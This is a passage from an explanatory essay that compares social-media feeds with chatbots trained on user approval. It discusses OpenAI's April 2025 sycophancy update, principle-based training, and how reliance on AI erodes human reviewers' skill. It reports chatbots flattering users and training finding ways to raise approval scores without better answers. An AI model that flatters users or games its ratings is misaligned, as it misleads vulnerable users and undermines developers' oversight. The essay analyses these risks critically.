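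Companies also drop products for reasons of cost and strategy, so the closure isn't evidence that users regretted their time on Sora. The pledge was still a better standard than most platforms have offered, since users would be asked about their lives over a set interval instead of about their visits, and failure would have a consequence. Its weakness is that users can't easily compare their lives with lives they haven't led, especially if the feed has changed what they want. Comparing users with a holdout group that didn't have the app would give a firmer answer.

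Even a reliable rating after six months would be hard to train on, because it can't show which of a chatbot's many replies helped, just as a mood survey can't show which posts did harm. Denton and colleagues add that diary studies and long-running surveys are hard to run at scale, that chatbots are only one of many influences on a person's life, and that the findings usually arrive after developers have finished the model.

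### Where the analogy fails

Developers can judge a chatbot's answers against written principles, whereas a feed's basic scoring formula adds up only the viewer's predicted reactions. OpenAI publishes such principles in its Model Spec, which already discouraged flattery before April 2025. The Constitutional AI method trains a model to follow an explicit list of principles, so that the model depends less on people's preferences.

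A rule against flattery has a substantial advantage, because it lets a developer mark down a flattering answer immediately, without waiting to see whether it harms anyone. This works only if somebody already knows which behaviour causes the harm. But the April update broke a rule that OpenAI had already written down, because no launch test checked for it. Denton and colleagues also note that methods based on principles still mostly judge one answer at a time. A hundred reassuring replies to an anxious user in a month may be unacceptable even if each one is acceptable alone.

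Chatbots also do a lot of work that people can check, such as writing a program that can be run or doing a calculation that a second person can verify. For such tasks, the claim that judging is easier than producing remains plausible. The history of feeds is little evidence against it, because a feed has no equivalent of a program that passes its tests.

Users generally ask a chatbot for something specific. Stray and colleagues observed in 2021 that many of the problems with recommenders ease when people make more of the decisions or state clearly what they want, as they do with a search engine. The most troubling effects came from passive designs such as endless scrolling and autoplay. A chatbot that answers a tax question is more like a search engine, but a companion that somebody talks to every night is more like a feed, and training on hearts produced its largest gains in that kind of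 conversation.

Chatbots are also a harder case because a recommender can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write whatever a particular person is most likely to approve of. This gives training many more ways to raise the score without improving the answer, and Christiano worries about this kind of search over strategies. Small effects from feeds are therefore weak evidence that chatbots' effects will also be small.

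Chatbots may also weaken people's ability to judge them. The claim that judging output is easier than producing it assumes the judge is skilled, but Denton and colleagues point out that reviewing AI output takes expertise, which relying on AI may erode. A doctor who has let a system read scans for years may approve its mistakes more readily than one who still reads scans alone. Thumbs-up ratings can't show how fast such skills fade or whether regular practice would preserve them.
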